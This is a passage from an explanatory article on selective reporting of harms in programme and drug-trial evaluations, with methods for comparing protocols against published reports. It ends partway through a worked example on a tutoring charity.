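# Selective reporting of harms in self-authored programme evaluations and AI developers' incident reports

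## What it means for an evaluation to leave out harms

Organisations often evaluate their own programmes, treatments or products. Charities report on their projects, drug companies run trials of their drugs, and AI developers test their models and describe the results. Such a report can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out harm that the programme or product did. Researchers in medicine and social science have studied this problem closely, mostly under the names "selective reporting" and "outcome reporting bias", and developed most of the methods for detecting it.

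The Young People's Development Programme in England shows how much an evaluation's findings depend on what it measures. The Department of Health funded the programme from 2004 to 2007 to reduce teenage pregnancy, substance use and exclusion from school, among other things. Twenty-seven youth projects enrolled 13- to 15-year-olds whom teachers or other professionals considered at risk. The projects offered mentoring, volunteering, arts, sports, and education about sex and drugs, and planned to provide six to ten hours a week for a year.

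The department also commissioned an independent evaluation, *Health outcomes of youth development programme in England*, which Wiggins, Bonell and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2009. They compared the 27 projects with 27 other sites that had similar levels of deprivation and teenage pregnancy. They surveyed 2,724 young people near the start and followed them up about nine and 18 months later. Of 244 young women in the programme, 38 (16%) reported a pregnancy since the start, against 13 of 202 (6%) at the comparison sites. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of pregnancy were 3.55 times as high in the programme as at the comparison sites. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.32 to 9.50, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Young women in the programme also more often reported early heterosexual sex (58% against 33%). Young men in the two groups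 did not differ in pregnancies caused.

This does not prove that the programme caused pregnancies. The young people were not randomly assigned, only about four in ten of those eligible answered the last questionnaire, and the researchers tested many outcomes. But giving more weight to the kinds of participant who tended to drop out widened the gap. The programme also ought to have had an advantage, because its projects had won a competitive tender that many of the comparison sites had lost. Wiggins and colleagues suggest that the programme may have brought young people into contact with riskier peers, or made them feel labelled as problems. They recommended against repeating it in the UK except in a randomised trial.

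Suppose the projects had instead reported only attendance and satisfaction. They would have said that 2,371 young people took part for an average of 173 hours each over 40 weeks, and that most of them rated the programme highly, as did staff and parents. All of this is true, and the evaluators reported it too.

A before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look better still. A notice from the National Youth Agency, which supported the projects, appeared in the trade magazine Children & Young People Now as *The National Youth Agency* and opened with the news that the pilot had reduced participants' temporary exclusions, contacts with the police and aspirations to be a teenage parent. All three fell among participants, but they also fell at the comparison sites. The share reporting recent contact with the police fell from 53% to 35% among participants and from 53% to 32% at the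 comparison sites. The share expecting to be a parent by the age of 20 fell from 48% to 34% among participants and from 50% to 30% at the comparison sites. Another of the agency's notices in the magazine, on an interim report, did mention that participants were more likely than the comparison group to have truanted or been temporarily excluded. Still, anyone who read only the opening of the first notice would have got a very different idea of the programme from someone who read *Youth project may have increased teenage pregnancies*, the magazine's news story on the *BMJ* paper.

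### The terms

A harm, or adverse effect, is a bad outcome that the programme, treatment or product caused. An adverse event is a bad outcome that occurred during the programme, whether or not the programme caused it. The 38 pregnancies can be treated as adverse events. At the comparison sites' rate, about 16 would have occurred anyway. The rest may be harms, though nobody could say which ones. Because causation is hard to establish in a single case, *Adverse effects* (Peryer, Golder and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, counts an event as an adverse effect if a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility.

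The denominator is the number of people, runs or uses among which harms were counted. Thirty-eight pregnancies among 244 young women is a different finding from 38 among all 2,371 participants. A protocol sets out what the evaluators will measure and how, before anyone knows the results. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether the evaluators dropped a missing outcome or never planned to study it.

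A self-authored evaluation is one that the organisation behind the programme or product wrote, ran or controlled. The Department of Health paid for the *BMJ* study and saw a draft before submission, but the study was not self-authored because the department had no influence over whether or what the researchers published. Most of the AI documents discussed in later sections are self-authored. A system card, or model card, is a document in which an AI developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. A risk report is a developer's periodic argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. An incident report is an account of a particular event in which a system caused or could have caused harm.

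### Four points at which a harm can disappear

In an invented example, a charity pairs 200 teenagers with volunteer mentors for a year while 200 similar teenagers wait for a place. Some mentors quit after a few weeks, and some of the teenagers they leave behind feel rejected and stop going to school. By the end of the year, 36 of the mentored teenagers (18%) are persistently absent, compared with 20 of those waiting (10%). Mentoring probably accounts for about 16 of the 36 cases.

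The charity may never look for harm. Its forms cover attendance at sessions, enjoyment and confidence, and nobody thinks to ask about school. This failure to look for or record a harm is called under-ascertainment, and it leaves no result to report. It can happen even in carefully planned research. Papaioannou, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Adverse event recording failed to reflect potential harms*, read 151 protocols for publicly funded British trials of behavioural, lifestyle and psychological programmes. In fifteen, the investigators stated that they would not record non-serious adverse events. Where they gave a reason, it was typically that they did not expect a behavioural programme to cause harm. That reasoning is circular, because without recording such events they could not find out that they were wrong.

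An evaluation can also miss harms by looking for the wrong kinds. Many of the trials borrowed their definition of a serious adverse event from drug research, where it means death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect or another medical event that the investigator thinks significant. A form based on that list is unlikely to record that a teenager has stopped going to school. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* (Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of what such a form can miss: the behaviour the programme was meant to improve gets worse, it improves while another gets worse, or participants feel stigmatised.

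Now suppose the charity does obtain the school registers, but nobody compares the two groups and the 36 cases stay in a spreadsheet. Or suppose an analyst compares the groups and finds 18% against 10%, but the team decides to leave the comparison out of the report. In either case, the published report may be identical to the one the charity would have written if it had never asked for the registers.

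Or the charity publishes the finding in terms so vague that few readers would recognise it. The report mentions "some attendance challenges during mentor transitions", gives no numbers, and concludes that mentoring is safe and popular. This is spin, which is wording that leads readers to a better conclusion than the results support. Adding the 36 cases to a total of several hundred mostly trivial events would hide them just as well, which is why Peryer and colleagues warn reviewers about such totals. Single words can also mislead. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting harms in randomised trials, advise against "safe", because readers may think it means there were no harms, when the authors may only have judged the benefits to be larger. They also advise against "side effect", which the patient representatives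 they consulted felt plays harms down.

Selective reporting, in the strict sense, means choosing which measured outcomes to report, or how fully, because of their results. The team that saw 18% against 10% and left it out for that reason reported selectively. Leaving the registers unanalysed also counts if a result prompted it, for instance if the confidence scores came out badly and the team lost interest in the rest, but not if the schools sent the data too late. The definition excludes a harm that nobody measured, because there was no result to influence the choice, and a harm published under a soft label, because the outcome was still reported. Checking a report against its protocol can expose a planned outcome that was dropped, but not a harm that nobody thought of.

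Under this definition, reporting is selective if the results influenced the choice of what to report, which can happen without anyone intending to mislead.

### Why harms are easier to lose than benefits

A programme usually has a few intended benefits, which its designers can name in advance. The possible harms are many and varied, and some are not suspected until they occur. The evaluators of the Young People's Development Programme detected the pregnancies because reducing pregnancy was one of the programme's aims, so their questionnaire asked about it. The evaluation was not designed to examine harm from contact with riskier peers, and the researchers who studied how the projects ran came across only a few cases of bullying and a few parents who worried that bringing badly behaved children together would spread misbehaviour. Planning for harms in advance, which a later section discusses,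 helps evaluators detect more of them, but not all.

Harms are also often rare. If a programme seriously harms one participant in 500, a study of 200 participants has about a two in three chance of including no cases. Even a fairly common outcome needs a large study. Wiggins and colleagues planned for some 2,300 young people in each group to detect a halving of a 4.5% pregnancy rate. With fewer sites and participants than planned, they could reliably detect only a fall of 62% or more. Researchers choose the size of a study to suit its main outcome, and Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li (2021), in *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1*, note that the main outcome is rarely a harm.

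Evaluators who have recorded many adverse events have to decide which ones to report. Qureshi and colleagues call the rules for this "selection criteria". For example, authors may report only events above a certain frequency. It is hard to avoid using some rule when there are hundreds of events, but a frequency rule can exclude rare, serious ones. An author who chooses the rule after seeing the data can also choose one that excludes an awkward result.

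An organisation that evaluates its own work usually suffers the consequences of admitting harms. A charity can use a report of higher confidence among its teenagers to argue for its next grant, but it may lose its current grant if it reports truancy.

### The reasons researchers gave

*Frequency and reasons for outcome reporting bias in clinical trials* (Smyth, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) reports interviews with clinical trial investigators about planned outcomes missing from their publications. The researchers compared trial protocols with the resulting publications, listed the missing outcomes, and telephoned the investigators, who had both documents with them during the call. They completed 59 interviews. Sixteen investigators had analysed a planned outcome but not reported it, 17 had collected data but not analysed them, and five had never measured a planned outcome.

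Most of the explanations investigators gave for leaving out analysed results were mundane, such as that nothing had changed, the result was dull or the journal was short of space. One investigator had collected safety data "to keep ethics committee happy", found nothing in them and did not bother to report them. Another had seen the outcome in just two patients, one in each group, and thought another row in the table would add nothing. That view is reasonable for a single trial, but reviewers can often detect a rare harm only by adding up small counts from many trials, which requires each team to report its counts.

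In one of the two more serious cases, a team found more harm among the people who had received the treatment. The investigator presented the finding at two scientific meetings, where colleagues thought it was probably chance. The investigator wanted to publish it, but the group worried about how service providers would react. "So we buried it," the investigator said. In the other case, the trial's main result showed that the treatment did harm. The team had also collected data on whether patients stayed independent, but never analysed them. The investigator said the question "just fell off the radar screen" while the team tried to work out what had gone wrong.

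Smyth and colleagues judged that the omissions had caused bias in 15 of the 16 trials with analysed but unreported outcomes, and that only one team had deliberately withheld its finding. Most of the others did not see why a null result was worth publishing. Deliberate omission is probably more common in trials generally than one case in 16. Of the 268 investigators the researchers approached, 18% of those with industry funding were interviewed, against 31% of those with non-commercial funding. Thirteen investigators agreed to be interviewed but could not share their protocols because of restrictions from their funders. The researchers acknowledge that those they interviewed may also have described their choices too favourably.

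Readers see much the same report whatever the motive for an omission. None of the investigators who had failed to measure or analyse a planned outcome mentioned the change of plan in the published report.

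## How often harms are left out, and whether it matters who wrote the evaluation

The 59 interviews with investigators help explain why harms are left out, but they cannot show how often this happens. Readers of an evaluation need a rough idea of that before they check anything, and they need to know whether to be more suspicious when the organisation behind the programme wrote the report. Most figures on missing harms come from medical research, while the evidence on authorship comes mainly from crime prevention, education and parenting programmes.

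### Harms that reviewers looked for and could not find

In a systematic review, researchers collect every study they can find on a question and, where possible, combine the results. They list the outcomes they want in advance, so anyone can check how many of the studies report them. Saini, Loke and colleagues (2014) made this check for harms in *Selective reporting bias of harm outcomes within studies*, part of a project called ORBIT II (after "Outcome Reporting Bias in Trials").

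The researchers took reviews from two sources. The first was Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, which published 243 new reviews across six monthly issues in 2012 and 2013. Of these, 92 named at least one specific harm. Most of the others named only a general category such as "any adverse event", and 17% of the 243 named no harm. The second source was a set of 230 reviews from 2007 to 2011 whose main purpose was to study harms. For each review, the researchers chose the most important harm, often with the reviewers' help, and checked whether every study in the review had reported it fully. Full reporting of a yes-or-no outcome meant giving the size of each group and the number of people affected in each, or an equivalent estimate with its uncertainty.

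Seventy-nine of the 92 Cochrane reviews (86%) lacked full data on their main harm from at least one study. Eight of the other 13 found no studies, so the figure among reviews that contained any studies is 79 of 84 (94%). About three quarters of the harm-focused reviews (173 of 230) also lacked such data from at least one study. Of the 931 studies in the Cochrane reviews, 705 (76%) gave partial data or none on the main harm, as did 4,159 of the 8,837 studies (47%) in the harm-focused reviews. Some difference is expected, because reviewers who set out to study a harm look for studies that report it.

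Reviews and trials omit benefits less often than harms. In the earlier ORBIT I study, 55% of 283 Cochrane reviews lacked full data on their main benefit, and 31% of the trials did not report it.

The people who ran a trial may never have measured the harm that the reviewers chose. To check, Saini and colleagues drew 50 reviews from each source, covering 1,178 studies in total, and read the publications of the 486 studies whose data were missing or incomplete in the review. In 93 cases the reviewers had overlooked data that were in the publication, which left 393 studies. In 126 of these the investigators had clearly measured the harm, and in another 208 they probably had. Using a classification described in the next section, the researchers suspected outcome reporting bias in 248 of the 393 studies (63%), compared with 50% for benefits in ORBIT I. Parsons, Golder and Watt (2018) found incomplete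 reporting in reviews too, with over a third of systematic reviews not fully reporting the adverse events outcome.

The 248 studies are 63% of those with an unexplained gap and 21% of all 1,178 studies in the sample. The paper's summary box misstates the 63% as nearly two thirds of all the studies in systematic reviews.

Even the 21% figure counts only suspected cases, because the researchers mostly inferred from the publications whether a team had measured the harm. They say that their classification does not confirm bias. On the other hand, they examined only one harm per review, usually a well-known or serious one, which investigators are less likely to leave out than an obscure one. They also could not fully assess half of the harm-focused reviews that had gaps, because the reviewers had discarded studies for having "no relevant outcome data" and kept no list of those studies. One study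 in five is therefore a rough and probably low estimate of how often medical researchers appear to measure an important harm and then fail to report it properly.

Reporting guidelines have not helped much. A checklist for harms in randomised trials has existed since 2004. Junqueira and colleagues, who wrote its replacement, looked at 13 reviews covering 522 trials and found that the share of trials reporting a given checklist item ranged from 9% to 69%. Trials published after the checklist did only slightly better than those published before it.

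### What journal articles leave out

A more direct method is to compare a journal article with a fuller account of the same trial, such as the long clinical study reports that drug companies write or the results that many trials must post in a public registry. (A later section covers how to obtain these documents.) In *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016) gathered 28 studies that compared published with unpublished information, most of them about drugs. Golder and colleagues use "unpublished" for anything outside a peer-reviewed journal, including registry entries that anyone can read.

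Where a published article and an unpublished document described the same trial, a median of 46% of the articles contained information on adverse events, against 95% of the unpublished documents. Taken at face value, these medians mean that 54 of every 100 articles would have no information on adverse events, and that the unpublished documents would have some for at least 49 of those 54. So when an article on a drug trial doesn't mention adverse events, someone usually did keep a record of them.

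Eleven of the studies counted individual events. A reader who relied on the articles would have missed between 43% and 100% of them, with a median of 64%. For serious adverse events the range was 2% to 100%, which is too wide to predict much about any one trial. The unpublished documents included more events in 18 of 24 comparisons of particular events, such as deaths or infections. The numbers were equal in three comparisons, and the articles included more in the other three, all from one study.

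Journal articles on drug trials also leave out deaths. *Duty to Warn*, a defence of the suicide warning on antidepressants, describes a comparison by Hughes and colleagues of 142 trials of six psychiatric drugs. The journal articles omitted 62.3% of the deaths and 53.3% of the suicides recorded in the companies' online registries. Clinical study reports are fuller, but they can also obscure harms. Other researchers who read these reports for four antidepressants found suicide attempts under labels such as "emotional lability" and "worsening depression".

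Some harms are left out because of the rules authors use to decide which events to list. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, one of the comparisons in Golder and colleagues' review, compares entries in the main US registry with journal articles for the same 202 trials. The registry entries gave all serious adverse events for each group in 99% of trials, and the articles did so in 63%. About 15% of the articles listed only events that differed statistically significantly between groups, a rule that excludes nearly every rare harm.

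It is less clear how much these omissions distort conclusions about a drug. Golder and colleagues found 20 analyses that estimated a risk both with and without unpublished data. Adding the unpublished data made 15 of the estimates more precise, but only three increases in risk became statistically significant, and one stopped being significant. They warn against taking comfort from this, since 20 analyses are a tiny share of the thousands that exist and estimates for rare events are usually too imprecise to be overturned. The gaps they found may also be larger than usual, because researchers who discover a big discrepancy are more likely to publish than those who find that the documents agree.

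*Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone*, an analysis of 35 trials of two related antipsychotic drugs, found 650 serious adverse events in the clinical study reports and 82 in the journal articles. Yet the relative risk (the rate among people who took the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group) did not differ significantly between the two sources. Articles can omit most events without changing the estimated relative risk much if they omit similar proportions from both groups. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 treated patients and 20 of 1,000 untreated patients have a serious event, and the article leaves out three quarters of the events in each group. It will report ten events among treated patients and five among untreated patients. The risk still appears to double, but the apparent extra harm falls from 20 patients per 1,000 to five. Patients need an accurate figure for the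 extra harm to weigh it against the drug's benefit.

Omissions are not always so even. In eight trials of MDMA-assisted psychotherapy, the registry listed 13 serious adverse events and the articles reported nine, according to *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy*. All four missing events were in the MDMA groups: cancer that had spread to the central nervous system, a broken collarbone, a faint, and suicidal behaviour. It is hard to see how MDMA could have caused the cancer. The suicidal behaviour might have been a harm of the treatment, but someone reading only the articles would not have known it had happened. Four events are far too few to establish a pattern.

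*Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* found that, for drug trials during the COVID-19 pandemic, the registry and the article disagreed about serious adverse events in 72% of publications and about deaths in 59%. A disagreement can be an error or a difference in timing, so these percentages are not rates of omission.

Far fewer comparisons of this kind exist for programmes that do not involve drugs. There may be no fuller record to compare with, since some investigators in behavioural trials plan not to record non-serious adverse events at all. The nearest evidence covers outcomes in general. *Selective outcome reporting in trials of behavioural health interventions* (Matvienko-Sikar, O'Shea and Kennedy, 2024) compared 29 trial reports from psychology and behavioural medicine journals with their protocols or registry entries. Twenty-six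 departed from the plan. Of these, 21 omitted planned outcomes, 16 added new ones, and 11 did both.

Researchers can have good reasons to change a plan, but some of these changes seem to have been prompted by the results. Five teams promoted a secondary outcome to main outcome, and all five of those outcomes were statistically significant. Three teams demoted a main outcome, and two of those outcomes were not significant. The numbers are small and the outcomes were not necessarily harms, but it would be surprising if teams that drop planned outcomes this often made an exception for harms.

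### Why developers' own trials show larger effects

These rates combine trials that companies ran on their own drugs with trials by academics who had no product to sell, so none is specific to self-authored evaluations. Researchers have tested whether authorship matters by comparing evaluations involving the programme's developer with evaluations by outsiders.

Criminologists did much of the early work on whether results depend on how much influence the evaluator has over the programme. By 2005, 12 reviews of programmes to reduce reoffending had tested this, and 11 found larger effects when the evaluator had more influence. A new analysis of 300 randomised trials then also found that evaluators with a great deal of influence reported consistently and substantially larger effects than others.

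There are two main explanations for why developers report better results than independent evaluators. On the cynical view, developers have money, reputation or convictions at stake, and this affects, perhaps unconsciously, which outcomes they emphasise, how they analyse the data and what they publish. On the high-fidelity view, developers get better results because they deliver the programme better. They train the staff, notice when a session goes wrong and make sure that participants receive what the manual describes. Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, concluded that the evidence did not rule out a substantial problem of bias, which is weaker than concluding that bias explains the gap.

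Which explanation is right matters to anyone deciding whether to adopt a programme. Under the high-fidelity view, the developer's figures accurately describe the programme at its best, and a buyer should ask whether ordinary staff can match them, whereas under the cynical view nobody ever got those results.

Both views predict that developers will report larger effects, so finding the gap in another field does not help to choose between them. Varying one thing at a time would help. Independent analysts could reanalyse the developers' data, which keeps the delivery the same and changes only the analyst. Independent evaluators could also compare sites that followed the programme closely with sites that did not. On the high-fidelity view, a sound programme should do better at the sites that followed it closely, and the best of these should come close to the developers' results. A third test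 is to check protocols to see whether developers drop or swap planned outcomes more often than independent evaluators do.

One case raised in the debate over Eisner's paper was Reconnecting Youth, a group programme for teenagers at high risk of using drugs. A US government agency had listed it as a model programme, and its developers had reported benefits. Independent evaluators found that it increased harmful behaviour, and that the harm grew as staff followed the programme more faithfully, so poor delivery cannot easily explain the result. This is one of the few cases in which developers and outsiders disagreed about harm, but a single programme cannot settle whether it matters who writes an evaluation.

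*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies of the same education programmes, using data from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of reviewed education research. It found that average effects were 1.7 times as large when the developer had conducted or paid for the study as when the study was independent.

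Comparing studies of the same programme rules out one innocent explanation, that the companies that pay for studies have better products. It does not rule out the high-fidelity view, because a company may give extra help to the schools in its own study. But Wolf and colleagues also found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to "bury" disappointing findings. A developer that commissions a study can withhold it or release only the good parts, whereas a government or foundation that funds one will expect a report whatever the result. Better delivery would not produce missing reports, so this evidence favours the cynical view for at least part of the gap.

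Because 1.7 is an average, and some of the gap may reflect a real difference in effect, dividing every developer's result by it would be a mistake. Eisner points out that nobody can recover a programme's true effect from biased studies without knowing roughly how large the bias is.

### The dispute over Triple P

The argument over whether authorship matters has been especially persistent for Triple P, the Positive Parenting Program, which teaches parents how to handle children's behaviour and has spread to many countries. Trials by its developers found clear benefits, while independent trials found much smaller effects.

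The developers' side has responded mainly by emphasising openness. *Management of Conflict of Interest in Psychosocial Research* (2015) uses Triple P as an example to discuss how developers can disclose their financial interests so that the public and other professionals can trust the findings. In 2019 Sanders, the psychologist who created Triple P, and colleagues proposed a broader framework for managing developers' conflicts of interest. Wilson, Marryat and Thompson welcomed the proposal but argued that any such framework must give priority to the need of researchers and those who buy services to judge the programmes objectively. They found much smaller effects on children in independent studies, defined as those whose authors had no known financial conflict, than in studies with developer involvement.

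The University of Cambridge reported on a check of 134 journal articles from 2008 to 2014 about Triple P and three other widely sold programmes. A lead developer of the programme wrote or co-wrote each article. In 92 of them (69%), the disclosure of interests was absent, incomplete or partly misleading, so readers might not have realised that the evaluation was self-authored. Full disclosure would fix that, but it would not change the results. Wilson and colleagues' comparison does not show why the effects differ, since developers may also have delivered the programme better.

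### How independent an independent evaluation is

Two criminologists who had developed and run trials of restorative justice objected that Eisner was looking for bias in only one direction. They argued that independent evaluators have interests too, and may get more attention by showing that a popular programme fails. Their example was a 1970s experiment with police patrols in Kansas City. It covered only 15 patrol areas, too few to establish an effect on particular crimes, but the evaluators' finding of no effect misled the field for almost two decades.

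They also offered their own record as a counterexample. The two criminologists had analysed four Canberra trials of restorative justice conferences, in which an offender meets the victim to discuss the crime, and found an average effect on reconvictions of zero. Independent evaluators of eight other trials, seven in the UK and one in Indianapolis, found a reduction. The developers also looked for harm, and found that arrests among Aboriginal offenders in Canberra rose by more than 300% in the group assigned to conferences, with no such rise among those who went to court. None of the independent evaluators reported testing for differences by race. The comparison between the two sets of trials is loose, because the countries, the offenders and the use of the conferences all differed. But it shows that developers sometimes publish harms from their own programme, including harms of a kind that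 outsiders did not report testing for.

The UK trials also show how blurred independence can be. The developers ran the conferences and a separate university team evaluated them, which is close to ideal for telling the two explanations apart. But the government then asked the developers to comment on the draft, and they argued that the evaluators should combine the seven trials and count how many times offenders were reconvicted, not only whether they were. The evaluators added this analysis and found 27% fewer reconvictions, a statistically significant result, although none of the seven trials was significant alone. The suggestion was statistically reasonable, since combining small trials is a normal way to detect an effect, but it came from the people with the most to gain, after the evaluators had written a draft.

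Vaganay (2016), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Government-Sponsored Policy Evaluations*, examined 13 evaluations of pilot schemes that the UK government commissioned between 1997 and 2010. One of them covered three restorative justice schemes and is very probably the same evaluation. Vaganay noticed that the headline finding of its summary was the eleventh outcome in its results section, and the only one with a statistically significant effect across all sites.

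Vaganay chose the 13 reports from a set of 233 because each had a comparison group and a main result that was not statistically significant, which its authors might be tempted to spin. He looked for seven practices that medical researchers associate with spin. He could check for one of these, dropped outcomes, in only two cases because departments did not publish protocols. Every report had at least one of the other six. The most common, found in 12 reports, was a poorly justified analysis of subgroups, but even excluding it, 12 of the 13 reports had at least one practice. Some of the practices are minor, such as failing to give a sample size. The most serious finding is that five executive summaries suggested overall success despite the main result.

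By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. The evaluation of Pathways to Work, a scheme to help people on incapacity benefits into jobs, used that threshold for administrative data but allowed 10% for its survey, on the grounds that the survey's sample of 3,291 people was smaller. Chance alone would produce an employment effect as large as the one found 9% of the time, so the effect counted as significant, and the summary called the results encouraging. Another evaluation for the same department used 5% with a sample of fewer than 3,000, and stated plainly that it had found no evidence that the pilot worked.

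Vaganay expected more spin where the government was more committed to a scheme, and measured commitment by the seniority of whoever had announced it, from nobody up to the prime minister. The 13 reports in the sample did not support this. Reports on schemes announced by more senior people had slightly fewer kinds of spin (r = −0.31), but with so few reports the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.3, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. If it is real, Vaganay suggests, prominent schemes may have had better-funded evaluations and closer scrutiny.

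He had no evaluations from outside government to compare with, so he could not say whether government commissioning causes spin either. He does cite some evidence of pressure. In a survey of academics who had done commissioned research for the UK government, more than half said that officials had asked for significant changes to their drafts. But the same government commissioned the evaluation of the Young People's Development Programme, whose authors published the higher pregnancy rate.

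### From inflated benefits to omitted harms

Nearly all of this evidence on authorship concerns the size of reported benefits. Most of the comparisons did not test whether developers leave out more harms than independent evaluators do, so applying the evidence to harms is an inference.

It is reasonable to infer that developers' own evaluations leave out harms more often than independent ones do. A developer that shelves a disappointing report also shelves any harms in it, and an organisation that stands to lose money from a weak benefit usually stands to lose more from a harm. But the reporting of harms might differ from the reporting of benefits. Drug companies have to keep records of adverse events for regulators, and many of the fuller documents in Golder and colleagues' comparisons came from manufacturers, so a self-authored document can contain more about harms than the journal article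 does. Independent evaluators also often fail to look for harms. And if developers deliver a programme more skilfully, as the high-fidelity view suggests, their participants may come to less harm, in which case a short list of harms would be accurate.

To find out whether it matters who wrote an evaluation, researchers would need to take programmes that both developers and outsiders have evaluated, define the harms in the same way for both, and check the reports against the underlying records. Until there are enough studies of this kind, nobody can quantify how much more sceptical readers should be of self-authored reports. Evaluations in general already leave out harms often enough that the absence of a plausible harm from any report is poor evidence that the harm did not occur.

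## Comparing what was planned with what was reported

A reader who suspects that a report leaves out harms can start by comparing it with the plan. If the authors said they would measure something and the report gives no result for it, they should explain why. Anyone with access to both documents can make this comparison without using statistics.

### Making the comparison

The comparison starts with the earliest document that sets out what the authors meant to measure. For a clinical trial, this is usually a protocol or an entry in a public registry. For a charity or public programme, it may be a grant application, an application to an ethics committee, or a logic model, which is a diagram of how the programme's activities are meant to produce results. The document should date from before the study began, because the authors may have revised later versions after seeing the results. ClinicalTrials.gov,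 the main US registry, keeps old versions of its entries. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 articles that made such comparisons, found signs that checking against the latest version turns up fewer discrepancies than checking against the original, though the difference could be due to chance.

The next step is to list every outcome that the plan names or implies. A logic model with an arrow leading to "fewer exclusions" implies that someone will count exclusions. If a grant application lists pupils feeling singled out as a risk, someone should ask pupils whether they feel that way. The list should also include how and when the authors planned to measure each outcome, because these can change too. In one of the review's examples, the investigators registered sharpness of vision at six months as their main outcome,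 then published the rate of new short-sightedness over three years.

Next, the reviewer reads the whole report, including the appendices, and marks each planned outcome as fully reported, partly reported or missing. Searching only for the planned phrase can miss outcomes, since authors often reword them. The reviewer also lists separately any outcomes that appear in the report but not in the plan. Finally, the reviewer judges for each gap whether the authors probably had a result, and asks them.

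### The outcome matrix

Someone reviewing several studies can put all this into an outcome matrix, a table with a row for each study and a column for each outcome. This makes it easier to notice when a study reports one outcome but not another that its authors must also have measured.

Kirkham, Altman and colleagues (2018), in *Outcome reporting bias in trials*, demonstrate this with a Cochrane review of topiramate, an add-on drug for people with epilepsy whose existing treatment does not control their seizures. The review covered 11 trials and looked for two benefits and 12 harms. All 11 trials reported how many patients had their seizures cut by half, but only six fully reported how many stopped having seizures. Investigators have to count a patient's seizures before and during treatment to know whether they have halved, and a count of zero during treatment means the patient is seizure-free.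 The other five teams must therefore have had the data, though this does not show why they left the figures out.

The reviewers had excluded a twelfth trial because it had "no relevant outcome data". Kirkham and colleagues put it back in the matrix because a report would also lack these data if the team had measured the outcome and suppressed the result. About a quarter of Cochrane reviews were still excluding studies for this reason.

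Inferring that an unreported outcome was measured because a related one was reported can go wrong. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*, applied this reasoning to trials of magnesium for asthma. One trial reported how long children stayed in hospital but not how many were admitted, which looked suspicious because measuring the length of a stay requires knowing that the child was admitted. But the investigators explained that all the children in the trial were in hospital anyway, so there was no admission rate to compare.

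Eight trials in that review lacked results on admissions, and the investigators' answers confirmed the classification for only one of them. One team did not reply and another gave an unclear answer. But for lung function, all three answers confirmed the classifications. A gap in the matrix is a reason to write to the investigators, and it can be worth persisting, since Dwan and colleagues got replies from nine of the ten teams they approached.

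### Classifying missing harms

For ORBIT II, Saini and colleagues devised a 13-point classification of missing harms. Its last column gives the risk that a study's results influenced what its authors reported.

| Did the team measure the harm? | Code | What the publication contains | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and compared the groups | P1 | Only that the difference was not statistically significant | High |
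| | P2 | Only that the difference was statistically significant | High |
| | P3 | Some figures, but too few to combine with other studies | Low |
| Yes, but clearly did not compare the groups | Q | No comparison | None |
| Yes, but may not have compared the groups | R1 | No results | High |
| | R2 | One figure for all groups together | High |
| | R3 | Results for some groups only | High |
| Probably, and probably compared the groups | S1 | Only a pooled total of adverse events | High |
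| | S2 | No harms | High |
| Probably, but probably found no cases | T1 | Full figures for all the other specific harms | Low |
| | T2 | No description of specific harms | Low |
| Probably not | U | No harms | Low |
| No, and the authors say so | V | A statement that they did not measure it | None |

In the P, Q and R categories, the publication shows that the team measured the harm, for example because the methods section describes a questionnaire about nausea. In the S, T and U categories, the publication does not mention the harm, so the reader has to judge whether a team doing this kind of study would have recorded it. Suppose an article on a drug trial mentions no harms, and the reader wants to know about liver damage. The right code is S2 if trials of such drugs routinely include liver tests, and U if they do not. Because these judgements depend heavily on knowledge of the field, Saini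 and colleagues had both a clinical expert and a methodologist assess each study.

The P2 code applies when a report gives no detail about a harm except that it was significant. This carries a high risk because readers cannot tell how many people the harm affected or how badly. In the matching scheme for benefits, which uses the letters A to I, reporting only that a benefit was significant carries no risk because the authors have not hidden an unwelcome result.

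Pooled figures also count as high risk, because "fourteen adverse events" could include several cases of the harm in question or none. "No harms observed" counts as full reporting, because it means zero cases in every group. The classification has no code for "no serious adverse events". By the same logic, that statement is a full report on deaths, but it is no better than a pooled total for a harm such as anxiety, which seldom meets the definition of "serious".

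Codes U and V indicate little or no risk of selective reporting, but they do not show that the programme was safe, because a harm that nobody measured may still have been common.

### A worked example

Suppose a charity tutors 300 pupils in maths during their other lessons and compares them with 300 similar pupils at other schools. The charity's grant application lists eight outcomes, two of which are harms: anxiety about maths and lower marks in the subjects that pupils miss. A year later, the charity publishes a report with the headline that 94% of pupils would recommend their tutor.

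| Planned outcome | What the report contains | Code | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths score at the end of the year | Four points higher than in the comparison group, with group sizes and a confidence interval | Full | – |
| Maths score six months later | No result, though the methods page gives the date of the test | E | High |
| Reading score | "No significant difference" | A | High |
| Confidence in maths | "Significantly higher", with no figures | B | None |
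| School attendance | Nothing | G | High |
| Homework completed | A note that teachers were too busy to record it | I | None |
| Anxiety about maths (harm) | Nothing | R1 | High |
| Marks in missed subjects (harm) | "No serious adverse events" and "a dozen timetable or wellbeing issues" | S1 | High |

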